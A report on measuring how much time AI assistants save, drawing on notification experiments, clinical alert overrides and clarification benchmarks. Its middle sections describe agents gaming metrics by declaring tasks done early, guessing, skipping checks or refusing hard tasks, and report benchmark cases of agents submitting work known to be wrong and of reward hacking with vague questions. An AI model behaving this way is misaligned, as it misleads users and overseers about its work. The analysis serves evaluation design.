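If h is 50%, the assistant should keep waiting unless each minute of delay makes the user lose more than 2.5 minutes. If the user has been busy for an hour and h has fallen to 2%, it should wait only if each minute of delay makes them lose less than 6 seconds. In *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, Achloptas and Horvitz treat this kind of trade-off more generally and look for cases in which a few simple tests can determine the best holding time.

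### Fewer notifications at Facebook and Instagram

Meta, which owns Facebook, has tested fewer notifications on a much larger scale. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a post on a personal blog, quotes an account by Meta's data scientists of an experiment in which Facebook sent some users only a few notifications, chosen for relevance by predicting which ones people would give the top rating in a survey. Use of Facebook fell at first, but the team kept the experiment running for a year on a hunch that greater satisfaction would eventually increase use. Use gradually recovered, and by the end, people who received fewer notifications were using Facebook more than those who received the normal number.

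The quoted passages don't give the size of the initial fall or the later gain, so the gain may be small. But they show that a short experiment can get the direction of the effect wrong, since a team that stopped after the initial fall would have concluded that cutting notifications reduces use. A company that makes its assistant ask fewer needless questions could see the same temporary fall in activity and reverse a good change.

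The data scientists attribute the recovery to unprompted visits and say that satisfaction also rose. Meta counts an increase in these visits as a success, but for someone trying to work, some of them may be the same kind of self-interruption that Iqbal and Horvitz recorded in Outlook.

Instagram has used a more precise method to decide which notifications to drop. It used to send its daily digest of friends' stories to the people most likely to click on it, and many of these were heavy users who would have seen the stories anyway. Meta (2022) describes an experiment that dropped each eligible digest with a probability of 50%. The company used the results to train a model that predicts, for each user,

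value of sending = chance of being active if sent − chance of being active if not sent

Suppose one user opens Instagram on 95% of days with the digest and 94% without it, while another opens it on 30% of days with the digest and 20% without. The first is more likely to click, but the digest raises their chance of opening the app by only 1 percentage point, compared with 10 for the second. If the number of digests is limited, Instagram would now prioritise the second user. Meta reports that this method substantially reduced the number of digests sent without reducing engagement.

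In Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025), the company describes a further step. It multiplies each notification's predicted engagement score by a penalty for resembling recent ones:

final score = engagement score × (1 − w₁p₁) × (1 − w₂p₂) × …

Each p is 1 if the notification is too similar to a recent one in some respect, such as author or type, and 0 otherwise. Each w sets the strength of that penalty. A notification that scores 0.8 but repeats both the author (w = 0.5) and the type (w = 0.3) gets a final score of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28. According to Meta, people received significantly fewer notifications a day and clicked on a larger share of them. The share can rise even if total clicks fall. If a person clicks on two of ten notifications one day and two of six the next, the click rate rises from 20% to 33%, although they found no more of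 them worth opening.

Both the Facebook test and Instagram's methods measure success mainly by use. The models behind Instagram's notifications are still optimised for clicks and time spent, and Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists the chance that a person will open the app as one of the system's predictions. This matters most for the method based on changes in behaviour. Someone who is trying to use Instagram less may be the kind of person whose activity a notification increases, and the formula counts that increase as a benefit.

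The randomised experiment would work well for assistants if it measured a different outcome, the total time users spend on a task. An assistant could randomly skip half of its low-stakes questions of one type, such as which format the user wants for a file, and act on its best guess instead. The company could then compare the time users spent on the whole task, including fixing mistakes, with and without the question. This would estimate the average value of such questions without anyone having to label them. Skipping questions about payments or deletions would be irresponsible, because some users would suffer mistakes that the questions would have prevented.

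### Alerts that doctors override

Hospitals provide the best evidence on alerts that require a decision where a mistake can do serious harm. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to the drug, that it interacts with another drug, or that the dose is too high for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can then change the prescription or override the alert, often by giving a reason such as "will monitor".

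Doctors override most of these alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Many overrides are reasonable, because the software may have no record that a patient has taken the drug before without trouble. Where pharmacists, doctors or nurses checked the overrides against guidelines and patients' records, they judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

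So many unhelpful alerts can cause alert fatigue, in which doctors respond less to a kind of alert the more often they see it. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* notes that fatigue from one kind of alert can make doctors less responsive to others. It cites a study by Topaz and colleagues at two large medical centres, where the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. The rise is small and could have causes other than fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become a habit, so that doctors also miss those that could have prevented harm.

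The five studies in the review that examined harm to patients all found more harmful drug effects after inappropriate overrides. Three of the five took place in intensive care, where patients are especially vulnerable, so the increase may be smaller elsewhere.

Results from one of the reviewed studies, by Nanji and colleagues, show why it could be dangerous to switch off the alerts that doctors override most often. They examined outpatient prescriptions from 2009 to 2011 and had clinicians judge whether the overrides were appropriate. The last column shows the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that the clinicians did not consider appropriate.

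| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly overridden, per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Dose too high for the kidneys or similar | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |
| Interaction between drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but most of the allergy overrides were appropriate and most of the kidney overrides were not. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have had no reason to treat the two kinds of alert differently. The share of appropriate overrides varies a lot between hospitals. In an intensive care study by Wong and colleagues, reviewers judged 87.5% of the kidney overrides appropriate. A hospital would therefore need to review its own overrides before removing any alerts.

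Poly and colleagues recommend revising alerts about allergies, duplicate drugs and the hospital's list of preferred drugs first, because doctors were often right to override them. But all 23 studies looked at alerts that were switched on, so they do not show what happens after a hospital removes some. Removing allergy alerts might make doctors pay more attention to the rest, or it might let through the few dangerous prescriptions that those alerts had been stopping. Poly and colleagues also mention the opposite approach, "hard-stop" alerts that the doctor cannot simply override, and warn that hospitals should use them judiciously.

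The warnings in the hospital studies are the closest match in this research to an agent's requests for permission, which users of Claude Code almost always approve. In both cases, the person can dismiss the message with a click, and a rare correct warning looks much like the many unnecessary ones. Doctors probably have an advantage because they are trained to judge the risk and often know the patient, while someone who approves an agent's command may not understand it. Reviewers of prescriptions can also refer to medical guidelines, but few everyday tasks have anything comparable.

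A hospital could test removing an alert by hiding it from doctors while the software still records when it would have appeared. Pharmacists could promptly review the prescriptions that would have triggered it and step in if one was dangerous. An agent's developer could do the same with a type of permission request, provided the actions are reversible and somebody reviews them soon enough to undo the harmful ones.

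## How assistants can score well without saving time

A developer who cuts an agent's permission requests will see fewer interruptions whether or not the requests were needed. Each of the other measures also covers only part of the time and effort an assistant demands, so an assistant can improve its score by moving work to the part that isn't measured. A company could do this on purpose, but training can also cause it without anyone noticing.

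| What the assistant does | What improves | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Declares the task done early | Time to completion, if the clock stops at the announcement | The user, who has to finish the job |
| Guesses instead of asking | Number of check-ins, clarification burden, time to completion | The user, and sometimes other people, when the guess is wrong |
| Packs several questions into one message | Number of interruptions, turns per task | The user, if the message includes needless questions |
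| Leaves checking and repair to the user | Time in the server log | The user and whoever receives the work |
| Favours easy tasks | Average time per task, percentage of time saved | Users with hard tasks |

### The five routes in the trip example

An agent can shorten its logged time by reporting that it has finished before it has. If the agent in the trip example reports that the trip is booked without paying for the hotel, the time in the server log falls from 46 minutes to 41. If the user then needs 8 minutes to discover the problem and pay, attended time rises from 15 minutes to 23.

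Guessing has a less obvious effect, because it often works. If the assistant skips the question about dates and books its best guess, the user spends 3 minutes on the request, 4 waiting and 6 checking. The clock shows 13 minutes, not 15, and the apparent saving rises from 35 minutes to 37. But there is a 30% chance that the dates are wrong, and a wrong booking takes 40 minutes to fix, so

expected attended time = 13 + 0.30 × 40 = 25 minutes

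and the expected saving falls from 35 minutes to 50 − 25 = 25.

Seven users in ten save 37 minutes. The other three spend 53 minutes, 3 more than they would have needed without the assistant. A company that reported the median saving would therefore report an improvement even if it counted all the repair time. The average would reflect the loss, but only if the company knew about the repairs, many of which would be phone calls to a hotel. Users who learn that an agent guesses may also interrupt themselves more often to check on it.

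Packing several questions into one message is harder to judge because it often helps. Each question about the trip, sent separately, takes 7 minutes of a busy user's time, 2 for the answer and 5 for the disruption. Three questions would take 21 minutes if sent separately, but about 11 in one message (3 × 2 + 5). Packing becomes a problem when the assistant adds questions that it would not have asked separately. A message with the three useful questions and nine needless ones would take 29 minutes (12 × 2 + 5) and still count as one interruption.

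Some tests are designed to catch this. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for clarifying questions, reports how often an assistant's question does not match anything that would distinguish one possible intention from another. A high rate usually means the questions are vague or cover several matters at once. But this measure could also penalise a well-organised list of questions that a real user would prefer to three separate messages.

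An agent can score better by leaving the checking to the user, because the server log ends when the agent delivers the result. Suppose the agent spends 10 of its 40 minutes comparing the booking with the request. If it skips this step, the logged time falls from 46 minutes to 36. But the user then has to make the comparison and might need 12 minutes for checking instead of 6, which would raise attended time from 15 minutes to 21.

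An assistant can favour easy tasks by refusing hard ones or giving up on them quickly. Suppose that eight of ten requests are easy and each take the user 10 minutes alone or 3 with the assistant, while the other two are hard and each take 120 minutes alone or 50 with it.

| | Handles all ten | Refuses the two hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average attended time per completed task | 12.4 minutes | 3 minutes |
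| Saving on completed tasks | 61% | 70% |
| Total time saved | 196 minutes | 56 minutes |

Both averages improve even though users lose more than two hours of savings. This example shows only that an assistant can improve its scores this way. To find out whether one does, a company would have to keep refused and abandoned requests in the calculation. METR's second trial had a related problem because its developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

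### HiL-Bench and the agents that did not ask

The most direct evidence is about guessing. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice that they lack information only a person can provide. The researchers, at Scale AI, took 300 tasks from existing benchmarks, choosing ones that strong models usually solve. Half required changing software, and half required writing an SQL database query. Annotators then planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total.

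In 42% of the gaps, a necessary value was missing. For example, one database task was to count the "quick" pit stops in motor racing, with no definition of "quick". Another 36% were ambiguous, and the remaining 22% contained a contradiction, such as a request about schools in northern California that named southern ones. The annotators avoided gaps that an experienced developer could fill with a common default. Without help, the models used for checking could solve at most 5% of the tasks.

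The agent could spot many of the gaps only after it had started working. In a test on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had to rely on the task description. An agent that asks all its questions before it starts working would therefore miss most of the gaps.

Agents could ask a simulated colleague questions. The colleague, played by another AI model, provided the missing information if a question targeted a planted gap and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". According to Scale Labs' public results page for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, agents were told that a knowledgeable person was available and that they should ask when they could not find something themselves.

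The table gives the results for four models. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model and type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Question precision | Question recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
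| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |

Trinh and colleagues report that success rates across both types of task fell from 75–89% with full information to 4–24% when the models had to decide whether to ask.

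Part of this fall comes from the scoring, because an agent had to fill every gap to solve a task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, which had four on average. If it found each gap independently, it would find all four in 0.61⁴ = 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts for 36% of the tasks. It solved 39%. A model can therefore ask most of the right questions and still fail most of the tasks. A user who wants a usable result would probably find this strictness fair, but recall is a better measure of how often the agents asked.

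Most of the models also had low recall. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, while Gemini asked 6.6, many of them poorly targeted. The shopping agents that obtained only 31.1% of their customers' requirements had a similar problem.

Ask-F1 combines precision and recall in the same way as the F1 score in *CONTRA*. Trinh and colleagues chose it so that agents could not score well by asking about everything. If an agent finds four of five gaps with 50 questions, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%. The formula has a small loophole, because a reworded repeat of a good question still counts as relevant and raises precision without the agent learning anything new.

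The benchmark also provides evidence that agents declare tasks done early. An AI model sorted more than 3,600 failures by type, and one type was submitting work despite explicit evidence that it was wrong. Claude Opus 4.6, working on database tasks with nobody to ask, had 20 failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or invented information, and nine of them were of this type. In some of these cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. In the software tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex resubmitted its work several times even after a prompt to reconsider it.

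Trinh and colleagues found that agents asked too few questions. A company that rewarded such agents for short completion times or few interruptions would be rewarding a fault they already had. These findings do not show that measuring time makes agents ask less, because the benchmark did not reward speed, its Ask-F1 score penalised only irrelevant questions, and the study did not compare models trained with and without a time measure.

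Newer models do much better. On December 5, 2026, Scale Labs' page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3%, Grok 4.7 at 76.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. These figures appear to be the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. They are not fully comparable with the original results, because some older models also score higher on the page than in the paper (Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3% instead of 24%). But that difference is far too small to explain the rise from 38.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same page.

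Current models, then, have some ability to tell when they need help. It is less certain how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary work. Two hundred of the 300 tasks are public, so developers may have trained on them or on similar ones. Every task also contains gaps, so the benchmark cannot show whether an agent leaves people alone when nothing is missing. And the success rate does not measure how many questions the agent needed.

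### Rewards designed to prevent gaming

One suspected cause of the low rate of asking is preference training, in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Someone choosing between a finished draft and a question may well pick the draft, since they can't see which reply would have led to a better result after a few more messages. Trinh and colleagues remark that neither preference training nor training for task completion penalises an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem, but they did not test whether preference training reduces asking. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Shaikh and colleagues which found that language models do far less than people to establish that both sides understand each other. Preference training could explain that finding, but so could other causes, such as training on text in which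 few people stop to ask.

Other researchers have worried about the opposite problem, an agent that never stops asking. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) describes a reward for this case, in which the quality of the final answer shrinks with each question:

reward = quality × γⁿ

Here n is the number of questions and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The reward prevents endless questioning, but it can also favour guessing. If γ is 0.9, an answer of quality 0.9 after three questions earns 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.66, while a guess of quality 0.7 made without asking any earns 0.70.

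*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) instead subtracts a fixed penalty of 0.03 per question. A medical decision that scores 0.90 after three questions gets a reward of 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81, so a question is worth asking only if it is expected to improve the decision's score by more than 0.03. This is the value-of-information rule again, and how well it works depends on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 0.30, training would discourage a question that improved the score by 0.20.

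Penalising an assistant heavily for asking questions can also make people wait. In a numerical example, Wang and colleagues varied this penalty. Their agent asked at once when the penalty was 1.5 or less, after three failed searches when it was 8, and after six when it was 60. The agent with the penalty of 60 would score best on an evaluation that rewarded fewer questions, although its user might wait longest for a result.

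Trinh and colleagues designed a reward meant to block both endless questions and silence. An agent earns 0.3 for each question that targets a planted gap and loses 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earns the share of gaps it asked about. Silence is unattractive because an agent that never asks earns nothing. The researchers also set the final reward to zero if the agent found no gaps. This condition changes nothing, because the share would already be zero, although they say it prevents a policy of never asking.

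In fact, the reward makes asking very cheap. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. If p is the chance that a question finds one, asking pays when

0.55p > 0.1(1 − p)

which is true for any p above about 15%. An agent could ask five useless questions for each useful one and still come out ahead. That may be sensible for a model that hardly ever asks, but a developer who kept training with this reward might end up with an agent that pesters people.

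Trinh and colleagues used the reward to train Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, in separate runs, each on 120 tasks of one type. Precision, recall and success rate all improved on 30 held-out tasks of the same type, although the reward has no term for solving the task. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and vice versa. So models seem to ask too little at least partly because they lack suitable training.

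Designers also disagree about packing. HiL-Bench gives a question credit for at most one gap, which discourages packing. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) subtracts a penalty for each turn and gives a larger reward for a question that obtains more pieces of information, up to a cap. This encourages some packing, but the cap removes the incentive to keep making a message longer. None of these rewards measures how long a person takes to answer.

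### What went wrong in training

The rewards above guard against behaviour their designers expected. In two other projects, researchers observed side effects of training, though only with simulated users.

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, built a benchmark called AskBench from exam and reasoning questions. They removed details that the answer depends on, such as a patient's age and medical history, from one half and added false claims that the model should correct to the other. Another AI model played the user and judged the replies. Strong models rarely asked clarifying questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had resolved every missing detail in only 12.4% of the cases it answered, yet it was right 56.7% of the time. Measuring accuracy alone would not have distinguished these guesses from informed answers.

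Zhao and colleagues then trained a small Qwen2.5 model to ask more. During the conversation, each message earned one of four rewards:

| Message before the last turn | Reward |
|---|---|
| A final answer | −2.0 |
| A question that covers none of the listed points | −0.8 |
| A question that covers some of them | 0.8 |
| A question that covers all of them | 1.0 |

A correct answer on the last turn earned 1.0 and a wrong one earned −1.0. The highest reward for a question went to one that covered everything, so this scheme also favours packing as much as possible into a single question.

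On cases with missing details, training raised accuracy from 33.2% to 61.5%. The share of cases in which the model asked a needless question, after it had everything it needed, rose from 0.3% to 3.0%, which seems a small drawback. On cases with false claims, a version trained on such claims raised accuracy from 44.3% to 54.8%, but needless questions rose from 0.8% to 46.3% of cases. The version trained on missing details did better on the false claims, with 62.8% accuracy and needless questions in 21.0% of cases.

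The reward may explain some of this. Read literally, it gives −2.0 for any answer before the last turn, even if no information is still missing, and only −0.8 for a pointless question. If the training software applied it that way, the model would be penalized less for asking a pointless question than for answering early. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between caution and efficiency, and suggest that developers could adjust it.

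They also tested whether the models would leave clear requests alone. The original model answered all of them directly, while the version trained on missing details answered only 62.5% directly. Every rate they report for these requests is a multiple of one eighth, so the test may have contained only eight of them. The result points to a possible problem but doesn't reliably show how large it is.

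In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked directly for questions that an agent asks only because they earn reward. Their method rewards an agent for obtaining information that affects its next action. After each user reply, the software compares how likely the agent's next action was, given the reply, with how likely it would have been if the reply had been hidden. The larger the difference, the more credit the question receives.

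An agent could exploit the information reward by asking "Could you tell me more?" The user's reply is often long, and it changes the agent's next step whether or not it contains the missing information. InfoPO therefore includes a gate that gives the information reward less weight when attempts at the same task vary in how well they turn out. In those cases, the agent can learn from the results instead. Kong and colleagues trained agents with and without the gate and examined the 10% of turns with the highest information reward.

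| | With the gate | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a specific missing detail | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Vague open questions | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, vague questions received a higher reward on average than specific ones, conversations became 30% longer, and the agents did worse at their tasks overall. This is gaming in the strict sense, because the reward for information rose without a matching gain in useful information. A user would have to write more replies, which an engagement metric would count as an improvement.

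In the same project, Kong and colleagues also observed a drift in the other direction. When they trained agents with UserRL, an existing method used for comparison, conversations became shorter from the start of training, and agents often committed to an action before they knew enough. A company that measured turns per task would have seen this as an improvement. The researchers did not isolate which part of UserRL was responsible, so the result doesn't show that a penalty on turns caused the drift.

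Simulated users are a weakness of both projects. They answer every question without losing patience or leaving for a competitor, so training with them can understate the burden that questions place on people. Real users might also reply to "Could you tell me more?" with a single irritated word, which would remove the reward for asking it.

### Less checking after a question

Even a useful question from an assistant can improve a time measure for the wrong reason. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 180 people each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip to New York. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the other half straight away.

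The researchers had prepared the answers in advance, each about 200 words long. Of the three answers each person received, one met all the stated requirements and the other two each broke one. For example, someone who needed a smart lock within a week might get a recommendation for a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could find the mistake by comparing the answer with them.

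| Average result | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds* |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76%* |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52%* |
| Faulty answers whose mistake the person pointed out | 38% | 30% |
| Mistakes the person later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Review time excludes time spent answering the questions. People who had answered questions were also more satisfied and felt less need to double-check, but their general trust in the assistant was about the same.

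Part of the reduction in review time was probably a real benefit. The questions allowed the assistant to follow people's preferences, and requests for changes based on taste fell from 19% of answers to 11%. People may also have read the answer faster because they had already thought about some of the options. But they accepted more faulty answers as well as more correct ones, so the questions had not made them better at telling the two apart. The evidence that they overlooked more mistakes is weaker, because neither of the last two differences in the table was significant.

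Most of the increase in acceptance came from mistakes about things the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of the faulty answers with such mistakes. They accepted 43% when the mistake was about something the assistant had not asked about, close to the 39% in the group without questions. In the smart lock example, the assistant might ask whether the person wants to install the lock themselves and then recommend one that suits this preference but arrives too late. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treat a matter as settled once they have discussed it. An answer tailored to someone's own choice may also look more carefully considered than it is. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

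The participants were paid and did not have to live with the lock or the flat. If they had, they might have checked more carefully, with or without the questions. The planted mistakes were also much more common than most users would put up with.

Attended time includes the time users spend checking answers, so weaker checking counts as a saving. People spent about 26 seconds less reviewing each answer and accepted 13 percentage points more of the faulty ones. If each accepted mistake takes 40 minutes to repair, as in the trip example, the extra mistakes add an average of 0.13 × 40 = 5.2 minutes per faulty answer. On these assumptions, shorter reviews lose time overall when more than about one answer in twelve is faulty.

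The question about dates is still worth asking because it saves the traveller an expected 10 minutes by preventing wrong bookings. The experiment used prepared answers, so it could not measure this saving. Even if every booking contained some other mistake, a drop in checking as large as the one Zheng and colleagues found would offset only about 5 of those minutes.

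## Combining measures so that they are harder to game

Employers had this problem long before AI developers did. Bricklayers paid by the metre of wall can earn more by laying bricks carelessly. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that when only some of a worker's duties are easy to measure, a strong reward for those duties draws effort away from the others. The best reward can therefore be much smaller than the value of the measured work would suggest.

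Suppose a worker has to be both fast and careful, and the employer can measure only speed. Leaving out an adjustment for workers' dislike of uncertain pay, the best bonus for each unit of effort on speed is

bonus = value of speed − care lost × value of care

where "care lost" is the effort the worker takes away from being careful for each extra unit that goes into speed. If a unit of speed is worth $10 to the employer, a unit of care is worth $20, and each unit of speed takes 0.2 units from care, the best bonus is 10 − 0.2 × 20 = $6. If it takes 0.5 units, the best bonus is zero, and the employer should pay a fixed wage even if it can measure speed perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this kind of model to explain why firms may pay fixed wages when they have good measures of output and their workers respond strongly to bonuses.

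A fixed wage works if people do both duties decently without a bonus, perhaps out of pride. Training has no close equivalent, because only the score guides it. A developer can still give speed a small weight, as the formula implies, or measure care as well.

Measuring care means pairing each measure with another that gets worse when an assistant games the first. In the trip example, an assistant that guesses the dates saves the user 2 minutes of answering but causes an expected 12 minutes of repair. If the company observes a share c of the repair time, guessing improves the recorded total only when

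2 > 12c

or when c is below one sixth. The company could miss most of the repairs and guessing would still not pay. But this assumes that it misses them at random. If it never hears about repairs that people make by telephone, training could teach the assistant to guess on exactly those tasks.

### Four pairs and how to collect them

| Measure | How an assistant can game it | Paired measure |
|---|---|---|
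| Attended time | Leave mistakes that appear after the recording ends | Later repair time |
| Question precision | Ask only the safest question | Question recall |
| Interruptions | Stay silent when the user needs to know something | How often users check on the assistant unprompted |
| Time to completion | Settle for a hasty choice | Users' regret some days later |

Attended time includes repair by definition, but any recording of it has to end at some point. Software can find later repairs by checking whether the user returns to the task or undoes the result. This takes no effort from users, but the software has to track their files, calendar or email after the task, which is much more intrusive than logging one conversation. The app could run these checks on the user's device and send the company only the total minutes. It would still miss phone calls and repairs by colleagues, so a few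 volunteers should keep diaries to show how much is missing.

Measuring recall requires a list of gaps. Researchers can build this list into a test without raising a privacy problem, but doing so takes a lot of work. For each gap in HiL-Bench, Scale Labs recorded a description, the exact answer and several wordings of a question that should receive that answer. When the AI judge accepted a question as relevant, human annotators agreed 97% of the time, and the judge recognised 91% of the questions they considered relevant. If the judge recognised fewer than 80% of those questions for a particular task, the researchers added more wordings.

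*iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate a phone, shows why recall and precision should be considered together. The test supplies a history of the user's behaviour, which contains some of the missing details, but only the user can provide the others. By default, no agent asked about more than 44.3% of the details that only the user knew (recall), and between 60% and 77% of the agents' questions were necessary (precision). Adding a clarification step raised recall and task success but lowered precision, so anyone who looked only at precision would have rejected the change.

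An assistant can sometimes achieve higher recall without asking more questions. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model called CLARITI matched GPT-5's performance on software tasks (36.8%) while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. It was trained to favour relevant questions that the user could answer.

The definition of a hit also matters. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) calculates precision and recall by task, so an agent gets a hit if it asks for clarification at any point in a task with missing information. An agent could therefore get perfect recall by asking one useless question per incomplete task. Counting each gap separately takes more work but prevents this. The rate at which agents ask about vague requests is an even weaker measure. In *CLEAT* (2026), methods with similar rates differed substantially in how well they told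 vague requests from complete ones.

Software can count both notifications and how often a person opens the assistant's window without one. Suppose a new version reduces notifications from six a day to one, but unprompted visits rise from three to ten. The user now leaves other work up to eleven times a day instead of nine. The app should keep only the daily count, because a minute-by-minute log of open windows would reveal a lot about how someone works, and an employer might want it for other purposes. A fall in visits can also be a bad sign. People in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues checked less after answering questions and accepted more faulty answers, so fewer visits are a good sign only if later repairs don't increase.

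Regret is the only one of the four paired measures that requires asking the user. A few days after a task, the company could ask a random sample of users whether, knowing how it turned out, they would hand it over in the same way again. Three days may be enough for a letter, but the question about a hotel booking should wait until after the stay. The answers can reveal problems that logs don't record, such as a hotel that was acceptable but on a noisy street.

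A user may regret a sensible decision that turned out badly, so a single answer about regret is poor evidence about any one task. Comparing two randomly assigned versions of an assistant largely solves this, because bad luck should affect both about equally. But to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a regret rate of 5% from one of 7%, a company needs about 2,200 answers for each version. If one person in five replies, it must send 11,000 requests per version. A company with millions of users can easily do this, but an employer with 300 staff cannot. The company also has to keep a record of each task until it asks the user about it.

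### What 100 tasks reveal about weights

Even with good data on both measures in a pair, someone has to decide how much weight to give each. Suppose an assistant handles 100 tasks, 30 of which need a check-in. Each missed check-in takes 40 minutes of the user's time, and each question takes 2. The selective assistant in the table asks 30 questions, 24 of which are needed.

| Assistant | Questions | Misses | Minutes lost | Ask-F1 |
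|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 30 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Always asks | 100 | 0 | 200 | 0.46 |
| Asks selectively | 30 | 6 | 300 | 0.80 |

The assistant that always asks saves users the most time, yet Ask-F1, the combined score from HiL-Bench, puts the selective one far ahead. Another way to write the score explains the difference:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + unneeded questions + misses)

An unneeded question and a miss lower the score equally, but an unneeded question takes 2 minutes, while a miss takes 38 minutes more than asking would have. If the formula counts each miss as 19 unneeded questions (and replaces both 2s with 20), always asking scores 0.90 and asking selectively still scores 0.80. Always asking then ranks higher, as it does when the two are compared in minutes.

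But the ranking in minutes is fragile too. If a question takes q minutes of the user's time, always asking loses 100q minutes and asking selectively loses 30q + 240, which are equal when q is about 3.4. At 7 minutes per question, the figure for a busy user in the trip example, always asking loses 700 minutes and asking selectively loses 450. The best assistant for someone with a free afternoon may therefore be the wrong one for the same person in the middle of a report. The selective assistant also does better when mistakes waste less time. With 2-minute questions, it loses less time overall if a miss wastes less than about 23 minutes.

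The table's figures also depend on people answering the hundredth question as carefully as the first. Users of coding agents often skim permission requests or approve them by default. If careless answers left three of the 30 problems unsolved, always asking would lose 200 + 3 × 40 = 320 minutes. That is more than the selective assistant would lose if asking fewer questions kept its users attentive.

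Any set of weights, even equal weights, rests on an assumption about people's time. Here, the assumption behind equal weights is wrong by a factor of 19. Evaluators should therefore measure how long questions and repairs take and publish the ranking over a plausible range of these times. If the order changes within that range, as it does here between 2 and 7 minutes, they should report that instead of naming a winner.

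### Single scores, limits and separate figures

Developers need a way to choose between alternatives in both training and A/B tests, so they will want to combine their measures into a single score. Minutes are a good unit because anyone can check the weights with a stopwatch. But a large gain on one measure can hide a serious loss on another. The score would also leave out strain, which can't be added to minutes.

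A hard limit prevents such trades. A company could minimise attended time but reject any version that makes payments without approval, however fast it is. Interruption budgets are also limits, and so is the condition Kohavi and colleagues set for Bing that people complete their tasks. But the choice of limit can decide the result. In the 100-task example, requiring recall of at least 90% rules out the selective assistant, while allowing at most 50 questions rules out the one that always asks. None of the three assistants meets both limits. A limit also gives a developer no reason to improve on that measure once the assistant is safely within it.

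Separate figures let readers apply their own weights. A person who works in short bursts between meetings can look for few interruptions, while an accountant can look for few misses. But a company can advertise whichever figure has improved, and twelve separate numbers don't determine which version it should release. It seems best to use minutes for routine choices, limits for harm that is hard to undo, and separate figures for anything the company publishes.

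At least one measure should also stay out of training. If a company trained a model on the regret survey, the model might learn to send a charming message just before the survey arrived. Regret scores would then fall without any improvement in the work, and the company would have no way to notice.

### Long-running control groups and audits of silence

Some effects appear only after months. Users may learn that an assistant guesses and start checking on it, or they may come to trust it and stop reading its work. To detect these changes, a company can keep a randomly chosen group on the old rules for when the assistant asks the user a question, while everyone else gets the new ones. A few weeks may not be long enough for this test. In Meta's year-long notification experiment, use first fell and then recovered.

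With a million users, a group of 1% would contain 10,000 people. If each received one regret question every three months and a fifth replied, the group would give about 8,000 answers a year. The company should keep counting people who stop using the assistant, because the most dissatisfied may leave first and make the remaining users look happier. If colleagues check each other's work, the company should also keep their whole team in the same group.

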